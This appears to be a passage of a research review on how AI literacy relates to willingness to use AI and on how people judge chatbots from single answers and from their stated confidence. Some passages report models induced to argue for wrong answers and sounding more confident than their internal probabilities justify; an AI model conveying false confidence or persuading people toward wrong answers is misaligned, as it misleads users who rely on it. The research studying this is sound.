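Tully and colleagues explain the link by comparing AI to a conjuring trick, which is less amazing to people who know how it works. When AI tells a joke, it feels magical to someone who knows little about AI, because joking seems to require a sense of humour. People who know more understand that a system can produce jokes by matching patterns in text. According to the researchers, the sense of magic leads to awe, which makes people want to use AI.

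Participants in Study 4 rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those with lower AI literacy scores agreed more. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, indicated that perceptions of magic accounted for between 10% and 30% of the link between knowledge and receptivity. Study 5 added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. In that study, the path from low knowledge through perceptions of magic and then awe could account for between half and all of the link, but the link itself was much weaker.

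Participants answered all these questions in a single sitting, and people who already like using AI may describe it more favorably. The paper's online appendix includes better evidence, an experiment that varied how magical AI seemed. Tully and colleagues asked 1,032 US adults to consider AI-generated music, describing it to half of them as enchanting and awe-inspiring and to the other half as practical and efficient. They then asked how likely people were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Willingness differed between the two groups by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The link between AI literacy and willingness looked somewhat stronger under the magical description, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

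This result doesn't refute the theory, because a few sentences of advertising copy may be too weak to change how people see AI. But it does weaken the marketing advice based on the theory. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that emphasizing the magic of AI can encourage adoption but may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. The experiment found no sign that this emphasis encourages adoption, and none of the studies tested whether it leads consumers to overestimate AI.

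### When the link reverses

If magic explains the link, the link should be weaker for tasks that don't seem to need anything human. Study 6 found this pattern when participants judged 26 tasks, ranging from predicting how funny a joke is to hiring and firing employees. The gap between low and high scorers was smaller on tasks that other people had rated as more objective or as needing fewer distinctly human qualities.

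Study 7 tested this more directly with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from a single field. One task in each pair called for distinctly human qualities and the other for qualities that people and machines share. For example, the news pair was writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts, and the health care pair was counselling dying patients and analysing test results. Tully and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one kind of task.

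Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on the "human" tasks, as the theory predicts, but raised it by 0.08 points on the other tasks. People who knew more about AI were therefore more willing to let it check facts or scale up a recipe, and less willing to let it counsel dying people.

These figures also support an explanation that doesn't depend on people finding AI magical. Participants of average knowledge favoured AI 1.17 points more for the shared-quality tasks than for the human ones. The gap was about 1.7 points among people one standard deviation above the average and 0.6 among those one standard deviation below. High scorers thus distinguished more sharply than low scorers between tasks that suit a machine and tasks that don't. On this explanation, whether people who know less look too keen on AI or too reluctant depends on which tasks a researcher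 chooses.

### Do low scorers think less of AI?

The paradox depends on low scorers rating AI as less capable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their willingness to use it. In Study 5, participants rated AI's ability to do seven things, such as composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. The difference was small: people one standard deviation below the average in knowledge of AI gave ratings about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than people one standard deviation above it. Low scorers were also more afraid of what AI might do to humanity.

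In a follow-up to Study 6, Tully and colleagues asked 203 people about ability again, using the same 26 tasks, and found no reliable difference. A sample that small could have missed an effect the size of the one in Study 5, so the two results are compatible. In another follow-up, with 202 people, low scorers considered it slightly less ethical to have AI do the tasks.

Low scorers' willingness doesn't come from a higher opinion of AI's abilities. When Tully and colleagues adjusted the Study 5 results for ratings of ability and for fear, the link between low knowledge and receptivity grew stronger. The studies don't show whether low scorers underrate AI, because nobody compared the ratings with how well AI did the tasks. For a task like piloting a plane, it isn't obvious whether a high or a low rating would be mistaken.

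### Careless answers and other explanations

Tully and colleagues measured what participants already knew about AI instead of teaching them, because it is difficult to raise people's literacy in a short time. They randomly varied the tasks and descriptions but not participants' knowledge, so some other difference between low and high scorers could be responsible for the results. Longoni called the findings "purely descriptive".

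Inattention is one such difference. Blind guessing on the 25-question test would produce about 7.5 correct answers, and in Study 4 a participant one standard deviation below the average got 8.5. Some of these people knew nothing, and others may have clicked through without reading. Random clicking also produces an average answer of 4 on a seven-point scale. If most attentive people lean towards the human, someone who isn't reading the questions will look unusually receptive to AI and will hardly distinguish between tasks. Low scorers showed both patterns.

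The researchers screened for inattention. Study 4 turned away 84 people who couldn't work out how many eggs remain when someone uses four of a dozen, and Study 6 dropped people who admitted to answering at random. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed an attention check, but the result stayed significant without them. Still, someone who answers a sum correctly at the start of a survey may no longer be reading by the end, so inattention could explain part of the link.

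### A second look at past use

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3. The original analysis averaged five kinds of tool into one score: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the negative link for the average score, then separated the writing assistants from the other tools.

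The link was strong for the other four kinds of tool. The estimated chance that a person had never used a given tool in the past six months rose from 50% for someone two standard deviations below the average in knowledge to 82% for someone two above. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was not statistically significant. The link became significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as Tully and colleagues instead of for age and income, so the analysis doesn't rule out a link. But the evidence is weakest for writing assistants, the kind of AI that makes claims about itself in conversation.

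Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people who know less about AI have tried a wider range of AI products, not that they are more receptive to AI in general. Even this may overstate their use. The survey named Canva, Zapier and Headspace as examples, but people can use all three without using an AI feature. A person who knows little about AI may count using a meditation app as AI use when a more knowledgeable person would not. Random clicking would also inflate reported use. For each of the four less common kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, and any careless answer other than "never" would register as use.

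Inouzhe Valdes reanalyzed data from the same 401 people, choosing the split after the data were public. The reanalysis clarifies what Study 3 means but does not test whether the result would recur in other people.

### Contrary findings

The best contrary evidence comes from *AI advocates and cautious critics*, in which Bewersdorff, Hornberger and colleagues gave a different objective test to 1,465 university students in the United States, Britain and Germany in December 2023. Students' knowledge of AI had a correlation of 0.00 with how often they used it. Students who knew more had slightly more favourable attitudes (0.13) and slightly fewer unfavourable ones (−0.13). With that many students, a correlation as strong as the −0.28 in Study 3 would almost certainly have shown up.

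The two studies asked about use differently. *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same students, reports that the survey asked how often they used AI for their education and in private life, from "never" to "very often". This was a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of them were probably thinking of chatbots. If so, the zero correlation matches the flat result for writing assistants in Inouzhe Valdes's main analysis.

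Other researchers report that people with higher AI literacy like AI more and use it more, but many of these researchers ask people to rate their own literacy. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 205 nursing students who assessed their own literacy on a 12-item scale. Their scores correlated with their attitudes to AI at 0.32 to 0.52, and regular users scored about 5 points higher than non-users. Such a scale partly measures confidence, and confident people may well enjoy using AI more.

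*A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. It combined 36 studies of 25,251 university students and found a correlation of about 0.50 between AI literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. The correlation was stronger when researchers had devised or combined their own self-report questionnaires than when they used objective tests. Bewersdorff and colleagues' students took an objective test, and their literacy had a correlation of only 0.14 with confidence in using and understanding AI.

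A 2026 study, *Latent profiles of college students’ AI literacy*, gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. It argues that people who don't understand how AI works or what its risks are become uncertain and distrustful, and so resist it. Study 5 supports part of this. Low scorers were more fearful of AI but also slightly more receptive to it, so fear doesn't always lead to resistance.

### Knowing little and using little

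In Study 3, people who scored low on AI literacy reported using AI more than other people did, and Tully and colleagues counted this use as receptivity. A lack of contact with AI therefore doesn't explain their willingness to use it. Even combined with the surveys, these studies don't show that light users underrate AI and embrace it anyway.

Knowledge of AI and use of it can even be linked to opposite attitudes. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people how acceptable they found various uses of AI. Those with a better understanding of AI ethics tended to find them less acceptable, while frequent users of generative AI tended to find them more acceptable. Researchers who measure only one of these traits could therefore mistake an effect of use for an effect of knowledge, or the reverse.

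Some people both know little about AI and rarely use it. Bewersdorff and colleagues sorted their students into three groups by knowledge, use, confidence, interest and attitudes. About 21% were "Cautious Critics", who knew less than average, rarely used AI and disliked it. *A study on the current status and associated factors of artificial intelligence* surveyed 389 nursing students. Those who almost never used AI had the lowest literacy scores, but there were only seven of them, and daily, weekly and monthly users scored almost the same. If people who know little about AI and rarely use it are typically Cautious Critics, they are wary of it, which is the opposite of what Tully and colleagues found in people who know little.

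Willingness to use AI is also different from believing its claims about itself. A student who would hand in a chatbot's essay unchanged might still doubt its claim to have read the whole library. Studies 1 and 5 include a statement about trust, but it concerns companies that use AI.

The theory about magic suggests how the two might be connected. If people who know little about AI think a machine needs a sense of humour to tell a joke, they may also think it must remember checking the figures to say "I checked the figures". But Tully and colleagues never asked participants whether AI has a sense of humour or any other human trait. They inferred that belief from people's answers about magic and from the tasks on which the link appeared. They also didn't show anyone a statement that an AI system had made about its own abilities, so it remains a guess that awe leads people to believe such statements.

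## Experiments on how people generalise from a single answer

People treat some of a model's answers as strong evidence of what else it can do and ignore others, so two people with equally little experience can form very different opinions of the same model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that links one answer to the next. The function takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's estimate of the chance that the model will get the second question right.

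### How one answer changes a guess about another

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey that never named a model. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, about questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests, which cover subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

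Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the early responses and used it to find pairs more likely to produce a revision. This gave them more revisions to study, but the full data can't show how often people revise their estimates in everyday use.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 60%. (GPT-4 scored 64%, but it was given ten examples of people's revisions, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000.) Wrong answers also affected estimates more than right ones. For a random pair of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after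 a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

One pair of questions shows how someone can come to trust a model too much. People who saw a model correctly answer an economics question about income, spending and saving became more confident that it could work out ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)). That would be a sensible guess about a person, since anyone who has passed an economics course can probably add and multiply. But when Vafa and colleagues gave both questions to Llama-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, it answered the economics question correctly and got the arithmetic wrong (the answer is −3).

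People can also trust a model too little after it gets a basic question about colour wrong. BERT predicts that a correct answer will hardly change their opinion of the model's ability in chemistry, because almost anyone could have given it. A wrong answer is more likely to change their opinion, but they then trust the model too little only if it is better at chemistry than they now think.

### Why a better model can do worse

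Vafa and colleagues use these errors to argue that a more capable model can be worse in practice, because people choose what to give it. Suppose a person has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic, while Model B can also do the multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus. The person works out Model A's limits and gives it only the ten arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. After seeing Model B do multivariable calculus, the person gives it all thirty questions, and it gets ten wrong.

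Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, both models score ten points. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, Model A still scores ten, but Model B scores minus ten.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with what people would have expected, as estimated by BERT. When mistakes and correct answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When a mistake counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, behind far smaller models.

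In the high-stakes comparison, GPT-4 scored only slightly lower than the best model, Alpaca 7B (0.379 against 0.392). At that setting, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong, so the comparison suggests that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models. It doesn't show that a cautious user would have been better off with Alpaca, because the score doesn't account for how many questions each model got wrong, and GPT-4 got far fewer wrong.

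### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

To explain the pattern of these guesses, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI system as an examiner judges a student, placing it on a single scale of ability and assuming that it finds the same questions hard as people do. They call this human projection.

An invented example shows how such a judge would reason. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong system correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system correctly answers 70% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones.

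| What the judge sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy question | 58% | 43% |
| Success on a hard question | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy question | 14% | 26% |

A student's answer is most informative when it is right on a hard question or wrong on an easy one, because weak students rarely get hard questions right and strong students rarely get easy ones wrong. But if an AI system's failures are unrelated to what people find hard, failing an easy question is no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

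In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They gave the same problems to adults online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including some that almost every adult solved.

Another 911 people, who earned money for accuracy, then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems. They gave it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate was 80%, only 2 points below its actual success rate, but they were poor at judging which problems it would solve. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

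Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem, then revised their estimate for another, one of the hardest. According to the paper's regression results, a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. A failure on a problem that 9% of people fail lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on one that 77% fail. People lost too much trust in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem, but its successes on hard problems distorted their estimates more.

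A typical participant initially gave ChatGPT a 65% chance of solving a hard problem, when its real chance was about 80%. Seeing it fail at a sum that nine in ten adults can do would have pushed that estimate even lower.

### Handing everything to the machine

If people place AI on a single scale of ability, they should find it hard to accept that AI can be better than humans at hard problems and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and the AI solved 66%. People solved only 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI again solved 66%, so the best policy was to give the AI only the high-school problems.

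Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and learned after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do a final batch of each kind of problem. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a typewriter effect like ChatGPT's, 34% of participants gave it every batch, including the problems that people did better. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" and removed all humanlike features, 15% did so, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

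Only 117 people took part in this version. In an earlier one, 309 participants weren't told which problems were grade-school and which were high-school. Fewer people gave everything to the black box in that version too, but the researchers did not find that more of them chose the best policy. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference in how many people gave it everything remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Chatbots talk in the first person and have names, so they resemble Morgan far more than the black box.

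### Parents and an unreasonable chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux ran their field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else.

In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where in the car to install it. The other half saw mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

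Trust fell after both kinds of mistake, but the drop was 75% larger after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones. When parents were offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, against 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That is roughly 15 people against 6, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for the link.

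Dreyfuss and Raux consider the parents' reaction a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are useful and a strange error is no sign that the rest are bad. The parents could hardly have known this, since nobody had told them how Dewey matches questions to answers. Their inference from two odd replies was reasonable, but it led some of them away from a source that would probably have helped.

### Aversion and appreciation

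In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the reverse in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with high expectations of a machine and lower them quickly once it errs. Dreyfuss and Raux add that projection can produce either reaction, depending on whether someone sees the machine succeed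 at a hard task or fail at an easy one.

A more recent experiment found a smaller penalty for failures on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, and a success would earn them 50 cents.

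The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made almost no difference (23 cents against 25), and chance could explain the gap. Participants saw ten results and a summary of them rather than a single answer, so they had less need to guess how one result related to the rest.

The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After seeing five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI daily or weekly. They also bid less than people with similarly little exposure who had seen five errors on hard diagrams. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to showing that easy failures put off the people with least exposure to AI. But Anthis and colleagues found it in an unplanned, exploratory analysis, and reading or watching things about AI is different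 from using it.

### What the age of the models changes

The real models in these experiments are now old, so their mistakes are no guide to what current models get wrong. The best model Vafa and colleagues tested was the original GPT-4, and Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics results come from a free 2023 chatbot.

These experiments examine what people conclude from the answers they see. That habit is less tied to particular models than the problem Karpathy raised, which was that people have seen answers from old or free versions. Someone using the newest model could still conclude too much from one brilliant proof.

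However, projection would be a good rule of thumb for a new AI model that failed mainly on questions people also find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux also analysed how projection would affect adoption as AI improves. In their theoretical model, people underrate AI at first and adopt it too late, because they give too much weight to its failures on easy tasks. Once AI is good enough overall to win them over, the same people overrate it and use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

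### Whether practice corrects the error

People learn about a system's accuracy from experience, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, saw the correct answer every time and repeatedly estimated the assistant's chance of being right in the next round.

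The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For example, a person might start at 50% and be as confident in that estimate as if they had seen two successes in four attempts. One more success should raise their estimate to 60%, or three in five. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would put this person at about 55%.

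Participants also carried opinions from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in someone's final estimate for one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the others. Some carry-over would be sensible with a real chatbot, since one that does poorly on one task may do poorly on many. But a user who first saw this assistant's work on grammar would have started by underrating its skill with pictures.

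Biswas and colleagues' participants found out whether each answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't. Psychology students had a series of conversations with GPT-4.5 about puzzles in physics, probability and logic. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, they had it argue against a correct answer that the student had given and felt about 95% sure of.

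| | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students who never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much warier of the bad adviser. Those who weren't told the answers showed no clear sign of having learned from four conversations with a model that was always wrong; the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, where students felt unsure about the last question, those who weren't told the answers gave in to the model about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

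Students trusted the model from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. The instructions called the model "an advisor" without saying that it was an AI, so the students may have been responding more to its arguments than to any opinion of AI. A model told to mislead is also an extreme case. Still, the results don't fit the idea that people need convincing before they will rely on a chatbot.

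With quick, clear feedback, people can learn fairly complicated corrections. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had people use a simulated AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. Over 50 rounds with immediate feedback, participants given an overconfident AI improved from 55% to 87% accuracy. Participants had more trouble when the AI was right more often the less confident it was, and 44% of those given such an AI still hadn't worked this out by the final rounds.

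People rarely get such good feedback outside the laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deduction may wait a year to learn whether the answer was right, or never find out, while a programmer can run the code at once. Frequent use alone may therefore not be enough for people to learn what AI can do. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed the same people in three waves, reports signs that they were coming to rely too much on AI for complex technical tasks, beyond what they could check.

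A low opinion of AI can also stop light users from getting the evidence that would correct it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, refusing to use AI at all is always a stable outcome, however good the system is, because a person who gives it no tasks never sees it succeed. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) similarly argues that workers who use AI cautiously cannot notice when a new version gets better at tasks they no longer give it.

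## Experiments on how a model's stated confidence sways its readers

People who never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right can still judge it by how confident it sounds. Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a number, so readers have to infer it from the wording. Experiments on how readers make these judgements are the most direct evidence on whether people believe what a model conveys about its own reliability. However, nearly all of them concern confidence in a single answer rather than broader claims such as "I can do your taxes".

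### What the model's numbers show and its readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its own answer, which ordinary users never see. For multiple-choice questions, they looked at how the model split its probability among the four letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". To measure readers' confidence, they showed participants a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

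The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, and each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, answered questions from a standard test of academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations the models normally give.

Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration between a model and its readers. For all three models, the model's internal confidence was closer to its actual success rate than readers' estimates were. Readers mostly overestimated the models, and with GPT-3.5 their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average.

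The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The score for each is how often a right answer chosen at random got higher confidence than a wrong one chosen at random. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Success using internal confidence | Success using readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
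| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' numbers thus held a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. People who rated themselves as fairly knowledgeable about a topic were also no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it than people who didn't.

The discrimination gap is the more reliable of the two results. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of the models' internal confidence, which probably brought in more hard ones than a random sample would. The two models tested on multiple-choice questions got only 55% and 50% right, so a reader with an accurate idea of how they usually performed could have looked overconfident. But an unusually hard set of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

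### Longer explanations and borrowed doubts

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. The longest explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The 179 participants saw a mixture of all nine styles.

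The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure", with every model. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare sentence, but the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare sentences, a difference that could easily be chance.

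A model told to sound unsure will also give reasons for doubting its answer. One question described a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it, and asked what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but added that the carts might be travelling in different directions, which is impossible for two carts stuck together. A reader who believed this would have trusted the correct answer less.

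The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The result is a simulation from existing data, since no participant used a chatbot that matched its phrases to its confidence.

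Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice versions. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use without a way to find a better one, and these participants had to rely on what they already knew.

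Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model's ordinary explanations sound more confident than its internal probabilities justify. Human raters prefer detailed, convincing answers, so training on their preferences may reward a confident tone. Or, once a model has chosen an answer, it may produce the text most likely to follow, which is an argument for that answer.

### "I'm not sure, but"

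Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% even after the neutral "I would answer it's". The task didn't use real model output, and people had little besides the phrase to judge by.

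*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a more natural setting. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023 and could look things up as they normally would. Most of them also saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional search engine but were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

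| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduced agreement and raised accuracy by more than chance would explain. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects that could have been chance. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. People were less interested in using the system again after first-person hedges than after impersonal ones.

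Comparing individual answers makes the contrast clearer. Impersonal hedges cut agreement with the answers that carried them from 85% to 71%. First-person hedges cut it only from 80% to 73%, which could be chance, but they seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, 44% of people in the first-person group answered correctly, compared with 33% in each of the other two groups that saw AI answers. Participants' explanations are consistent with this. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones, who more often blamed the question or conflicting sources.

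Kim and colleagues added hedges to answers at random, so a hedge was no clue to whether an answer was wrong. Hedging still raised accuracy because this system was wrong half the time, while people without it got 74% right. Any general push towards distrust would have helped. In the researchers' estimates, first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8 points when it was wrong. A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that such hedges help only if more than about a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. A system that is right nine times out of ten would therefore make its readers less accurate by hedging at random.

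### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) focuses on the aim of a model's hedges. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells GPT-4.1 which piece to place but can't see what it does. An instruction like "the pink piece" may fit several pieces. Participants read GPT-4.1's reply and chose whether to accept the move or step in. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

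| Reply that participants read | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79% | 78% |
| Reply plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the researchers on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the original replies, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A plain description helped a lot, because people could check it against the instruction without judging how sure the model was. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, but only someone who already knows the right piece can tell which moves to hedge.

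For the last version, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how it would divide its belief among the pieces and added a hedge where the belief was widely spread. These hedges were close to random, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Participants took them just as seriously, thinking GPT-4.1 sounded equally unsure in both hedged versions, and when a right move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Overall, they were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who had read only the descriptions.

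People don't always read a sign of doubt as a reason for caution. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words in a model's output made people agree with the model more.

### When it is sensible to believe the model

It is reasonable to rely on a model's stated confidence if the model is right more often when it says it is sure. Suppose that a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right, and that it says "I'm sure" with 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. An answer with the phrase is then right 88% of the time (63 out of 72), and an answer without it 25% of the time (7 out of 28), so a reader who ignored the phrase would lose useful evidence. But if the chatbot says "I'm sure" with 27 of its wrong answers instead of 9, its answers are right 70% of the time with or without the phrase, and the phrase doesn't help a reader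 judge which ones are right.

On realistic factual questions, models' confidence scores typically rank a right answer above a wrong one in 70% to 85% of pairs, according to the review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). Steyvers and colleagues' work suggests that readers would use this information if the wording conveyed it. Because readers tend to follow the wording, they are helped when it fits the model's confidence and misled when it is arbitrary. The puzzle game showed the same pattern. Teaching people to ignore everything a model says about its confidence would protect them from misleading hedges but also deprive them of useful ones.

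A reader can't tell from one answer which kind of chatbot wrote it, though, and the answer's tone may be unrelated to its accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models from 2024 to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models stated higher confidence as experts, but their accuracy was about the same. A company that tells its chatbot it is an expert might therefore make it sound surer without making it more accurate. With enough feedback, users could learn to discount the tone, as Li and Steyvers's participants did.

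### Systems that present themselves as competent

Fewer researchers have varied what a system conveys about its competence in general, and most have done so indirectly. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested a chatbot with a visible "thinking" stage framed as expertise. Some participants took this as a reason to trust the advice, and one said the chatbot had taken time to reach a logical answer. The display led several others to expect more personal or sophisticated suggestions than they got.

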